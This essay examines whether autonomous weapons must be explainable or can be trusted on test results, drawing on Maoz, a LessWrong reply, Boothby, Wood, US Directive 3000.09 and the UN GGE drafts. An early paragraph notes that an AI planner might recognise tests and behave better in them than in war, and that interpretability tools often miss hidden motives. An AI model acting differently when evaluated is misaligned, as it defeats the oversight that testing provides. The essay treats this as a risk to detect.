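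Behavioural tests could reveal whether an autonomous weapon's planning software aims to harm hospitals. Engineers could give the planner 200 pairs of munitions stores that are identical except that one in each pair has a hospital nearby. A planner indifferent to hospitals would choose the store near the hospital about 100 times. If the planner chose that store 140 times, chance would be a very poor explanation.

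But testers must first think to check for harm to hospitals. The planner might instead gain from damaging a waterworks or blocking the road that ambulances use, and testers can't vary every detail of the situation. It might also recognise the tests and behave better in them than in war, as the experiments on Claude suggest is possible. Tools that read a model's activations could help testers find aims to test for, though even the best usually miss a deliberately hidden motive. Maoz is right that testing performance alone can miss a dangerous aim, but for now the most practical way to test for one is usually to change the situation and watch what the system does.

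### Error rates instead of intentions

*Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, accepts that armies are using AI they don't understand well, and supports research into its inner workings. But it rejects talk of machine intentions. It argues that a targeting model doesn't intend anything, just as a thermostat doesn't want a room to be warm, but that the model does make errors, which engineers can measure.

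This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "intent". If a machine's intent is only its objective and plan, the test with paired munitions stores measures it without assuming that the machine has a mind, and both sides could accept the result.

The reply proposes building targeting systems from small, specialised programs and testing each one thoroughly. One program might estimate civilian harm, another flag outdated information, and another check a strike against the rules of engagement. Armies would publish the error rates, and each program would have to do better than the people who do that job now. The reply compares a commander who uses such a system to a naval officer who fires a Tomahawk missile. The officer is accountable for the decision to fire and has to know what the missile can do and how it can fail, but doesn't have to know how its guidance algorithm works.

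The comparison is less convincing for an autonomous weapon. People choose a Tomahawk's target, so its guidance mainly affects whether it reaches that target. The software in an autonomous weapon also selects what to attack, and the rule of distinction governs that choice.

Establishing a low error rate also takes many trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials.

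An enemy can change the conditions on purpose. Suppose testers try the ground robot equally often in ten kinds of weather and visibility. In nine of them it confuses army trucks with farm trucks 1 time in 1,000, but in thick smoke it does so half the time. Its average error rate is about 5 per cent. An enemy who discovers the weakness can raise that rate to 50 per cent by lighting fires beside the road whenever a convoy is due.

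The reply calls for adversarial tests and for monitoring of deployed systems, which would catch some of these weaknesses. But testers have to guess what the enemy will try, while an enemy who captures a robot can experiment on it in private. The Marines who hid under a cardboard box had a similar advantage. Understanding the system helps because an engineer who knows that the robot recognises trucks by their heat can predict that fires will cause errors.

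Testing small programs separately can also miss faults in how they work together, such as one program passing a weak guess to the next as a firm report. The human baseline may be hard to find, since armies seldom publish how often their targeting staff make mistakes.

The reply suggests that a program that flagged old data might have prevented the Minab strike. But commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings in that case, and measuring the program's accuracy wouldn't show whether people in a hurry would act on its warnings. The reply also assumes that an AI model helped to choose the school, which nobody has established.

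### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In the Lieber Institute article *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, poses ten questions and leaves several open. One is whether an attack can count as discriminate if nobody can explain the outcome of the AI process behind it. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with weapons that soldiers can't aim at a specific military target or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires.

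Boothby's question is largely about prediction. It concerns an attack process whose outcome nobody can predict and whose compliance with the proportionality rule nobody can determine reliably enough. Such a process would be very hard to defend. But a weapon can be predictable even if nobody can explain its behavior, and the treaty's rule about targets and effects doesn't obviously prohibit such a weapon.

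Boothby then questions whether good test results can replace an explanation, because a system can reach the right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. Suppose that in every test the tanks had just driven into position and the farm trucks had been parked overnight. The robot could score 100 per cent by calling anything with a warm engine a tank. It would then mistake every truck that drove up to the bridge for a tank, because the truck's engine would be warm too.

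A further test with cold tanks and warm trucks would expose the mistake, but somebody would have to suspect that warmth mattered to think of running it. A heat map that highlighted the engines might raise that suspicion, and the new test could then confirm it, so explanations and tests work better together than alone. The LessWrong reply comes close to this view when it recommends treating explanations of a system's reasons as hypotheses.

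Boothby expects governments to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a minimum for each use. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a ten, and most other uses of force would need a high score. Trustworthiness is hard to measure, however, since a robot that had passed every test by looking for warm engines might score close to ten.

Boothby also wants testers to have a complete list of what can make a system go wrong, including bias, hacking and deception by the AI, and to test for all of it. Such a list is unlikely to be complete, because an enemy will keep looking for new ways to make the system fail. It would be more achievable to require testers to check that a system reliably alerts its operator when it isn't working as designed. A warning like that about their identification equipment would have been useful to the crew of the Gettysburg.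 But it wouldn't help with the warm engines, because the robot would be working normally.

Boothby thinks commanders may generally assume that the weapons their government issues are lawful, within any limits stated in the legal review. But a review normally covers only the circumstances in which the government intends to use the weapon. If the government approved the ground robot for attacking tanks in open country, the lieutenant can't assume that it is lawful to use it on trucks at a busy bridge. So even a lieutenant who leaves the testing to others has to understand enough to notice when a planned use differs from the approved one.

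Boothby also doubts that governments would accept a rule against all unexplained systems. Some weapons already search for and identify targets by themselves, and a country fighting for survival will want any technology that gives it an advantage. This is a good reason to expect governments to break or resist such a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would be wrong.

### Handlers and working dogs

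Nathan Wood, in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, expects advanced AI to remain partly opaque and asks how soldiers can use it responsibly anyway. Wood's model is the handler of a combat assault dog, who has trained with the dog, knows what tends to upset it and decides when to let it off the leash. Wood argues that soldiers who will use an AI system should help train it, try to trick it into making mistakes, and take part in repairs and retraining after missions. They should refuse to use it in a particular place if doing so seems too dangerous to civilians.

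Philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine kills the wrong person and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Wood replies that the machine's handler is responsible for it, as a dog handler is responsible for a dog, because judging when the machine might make a mistake is central to the handler's job.

Wood also uses work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to distinguish trust in a machine's performance from moral trust. A drone that hits every enemy vehicle it finds performs well, but it doesn't deserve moral trust if it strikes regardless of who is nearby. Another drone might strike less often because it doesn't fire when civilians are close, so a test that counted only hits would favour the first drone, which is more dangerous.

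Some evidence suggests that people can learn about a machine this way. The after-action reviews at Oregon State University helped people find flaws in a program's reasoning, and Wood's handlers would do something similar over months.

Wood points out several limits to the comparison with dogs. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while software fails because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference, so a handler has to look for different signs. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines meant to be expendable. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

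Networked machines can also share a fault. Suppose a dog and a drone each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target on a mission. A hundred dogs will together make about one mistake per mission. A hundred drones with the same software will also average one, but if the same trigger affects them all, they might make no mistakes on 99 missions, giving their handler no warning, and then make a hundred on the next.

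Handlers also need time to become familiar with a system, and they may often have to start again because software changes faster than dogs do. Wood's approach would suit a small unit with a few expensive machines better than an army that uses up thousands of cheap drones a week, because the army's pilots can't all help to train the software.

Responsibility can be clearly assigned to the wrong person. If a company trained a robot on mislabelled pictures and the lieutenant handling it could not have discovered this by working with it, punishing the lieutenant would be unfair and would not correct the training data. A handler can reasonably answer for using the robot where it was likely to fail, but its makers and the officials who approved it should answer for faults that only they could have found.

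### The objection that people are opaque too

Wood observes that soldiers trust one another without being able to see into each other's minds, so trust can't depend on transparency. *Measure what the machine does not what it means* adds that the human chain of command also hides a lot. A commander may see only a slide that reduces hours of confusion to a few bullet points. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people sometimes can't accurately report even their own reasons.

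Boothby accepts that people make mistakes, and that they probably make more as war speeds up, but thinks others can identify and understand a human error, forgive it and learn from it. When an AI system makes a mistake, investigators may not find out what went wrong in time to prevent a repeat, or at all.

The accident investigations only partly support this. Fogarty's inquiry never established why a sailor on the Vincennes misreported the airliner's altitude, whereas the British inquiry into the Tornado traced the machine's error to its written criteria. The difference between learned policies and systems with written rules therefore matters more than the difference between people and machines.

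Engineers may also be able to correct a learned policy without fully diagnosing its errors, by retraining it on the cases it got wrong. The correction can reach every copy of the software overnight, whereas an army has to teach the same lesson to each new lieutenant. But without a diagnosis, engineers can't be sure that they have fixed the cause or that retraining hasn't introduced a new fault.

People have a fairly good idea of how other people fail. A sergeant who sees that the lieutenant is exhausted will double-check an order, but few soldiers have a similar sense of when a neural network is about to go wrong. Armies have also spent centuries developing training, ranks and courts martial to control people whose reasoning they can't inspect. An army can't court-martial a robot, and scrapping one robot won't deter others. It would be unreasonable to demand perfect explanations from machines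 when people can't give them either, but armies may still need explanations to use machines safely in cases where they wouldn't need them from people.

### What American policy requires

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare, and the function within a weapon. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Major Jason DiNapoli argues that the Defense Department should have "meaningful human control" of AI, a phrase the directive doesn't use.

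The directive also calls for the relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", including how its developers made it and how to operate it. As Wood points out, it doesn't explain how they should acquire this understanding. Other provisions call for controls that trained operators can readily understand, and for realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Under the directive, testing therefore can't replace understanding, but officials decide how much understanding is "appropriate".

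A separate Pentagon manual from December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees such testing to cut its staff by about half. The case for relying on test results instead of an explanation is weaker when a military does less independent testing.

### The word "explainable" in the UN drafts

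Diplomats at the UN talks have repeatedly changed their minds about whether to require explanations. An early draft called for states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS left this out. It instead called for those people to be able to anticipate and control the effects, and for states to use realistic testing and training to make sure people understood what the weapon could and couldn't do. It also called for understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias.

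This brought the text closer to the LessWrong reply's position, since a commander could meet much of what the text required by knowing how the weapon performed in tests. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the deletion and asked for the old wording to be restored.

All four requirements had returned by July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), they now applied to the weapon's operation and functioning, whereas the early draft had mentioned only its effects. This seems more demanding, because a commander might foresee a weapon's effects without knowing how it functions. The later draft would also prohibit using a weapon if its users couldn't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC reads the two provisions together, as ways to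 implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

The chair revised the paragraph again on 3 September. In an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that understanding "is difficult to ensure", so the new text would ensure only that people were able to understand. Some delegations had also complained that terms in the paragraph had no agreed meaning in the laws of war, and the chair added wording to clarify them. This text was still a draft, and the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a separate final report.

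The change is realistic, since no government can guarantee what a tired lieutenant understands. But it makes the duty easier to meet. A government could comply by supplying an accurate manual and a short course, even if the lieutenant had forgotten most of both. How strict the duty is would depend largely on who has to be able to understand the weapon, because its designer might easily understand something that its operator never could.

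Limiting what a weapon may attack would reduce the need for understanding. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank normally remains a military target, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it is difficult to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Earlier drafts included the restriction to military objects, but the July draft included neither that restriction nor a ban on targeting people.

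None of this wording is binding yet. At the November conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Jurist reports that, under the compromise, governments will decide whether an instrument should be binding only after the expert group has drafted it. Even if diplomats agree to require explanations, the requirement may not be binding.
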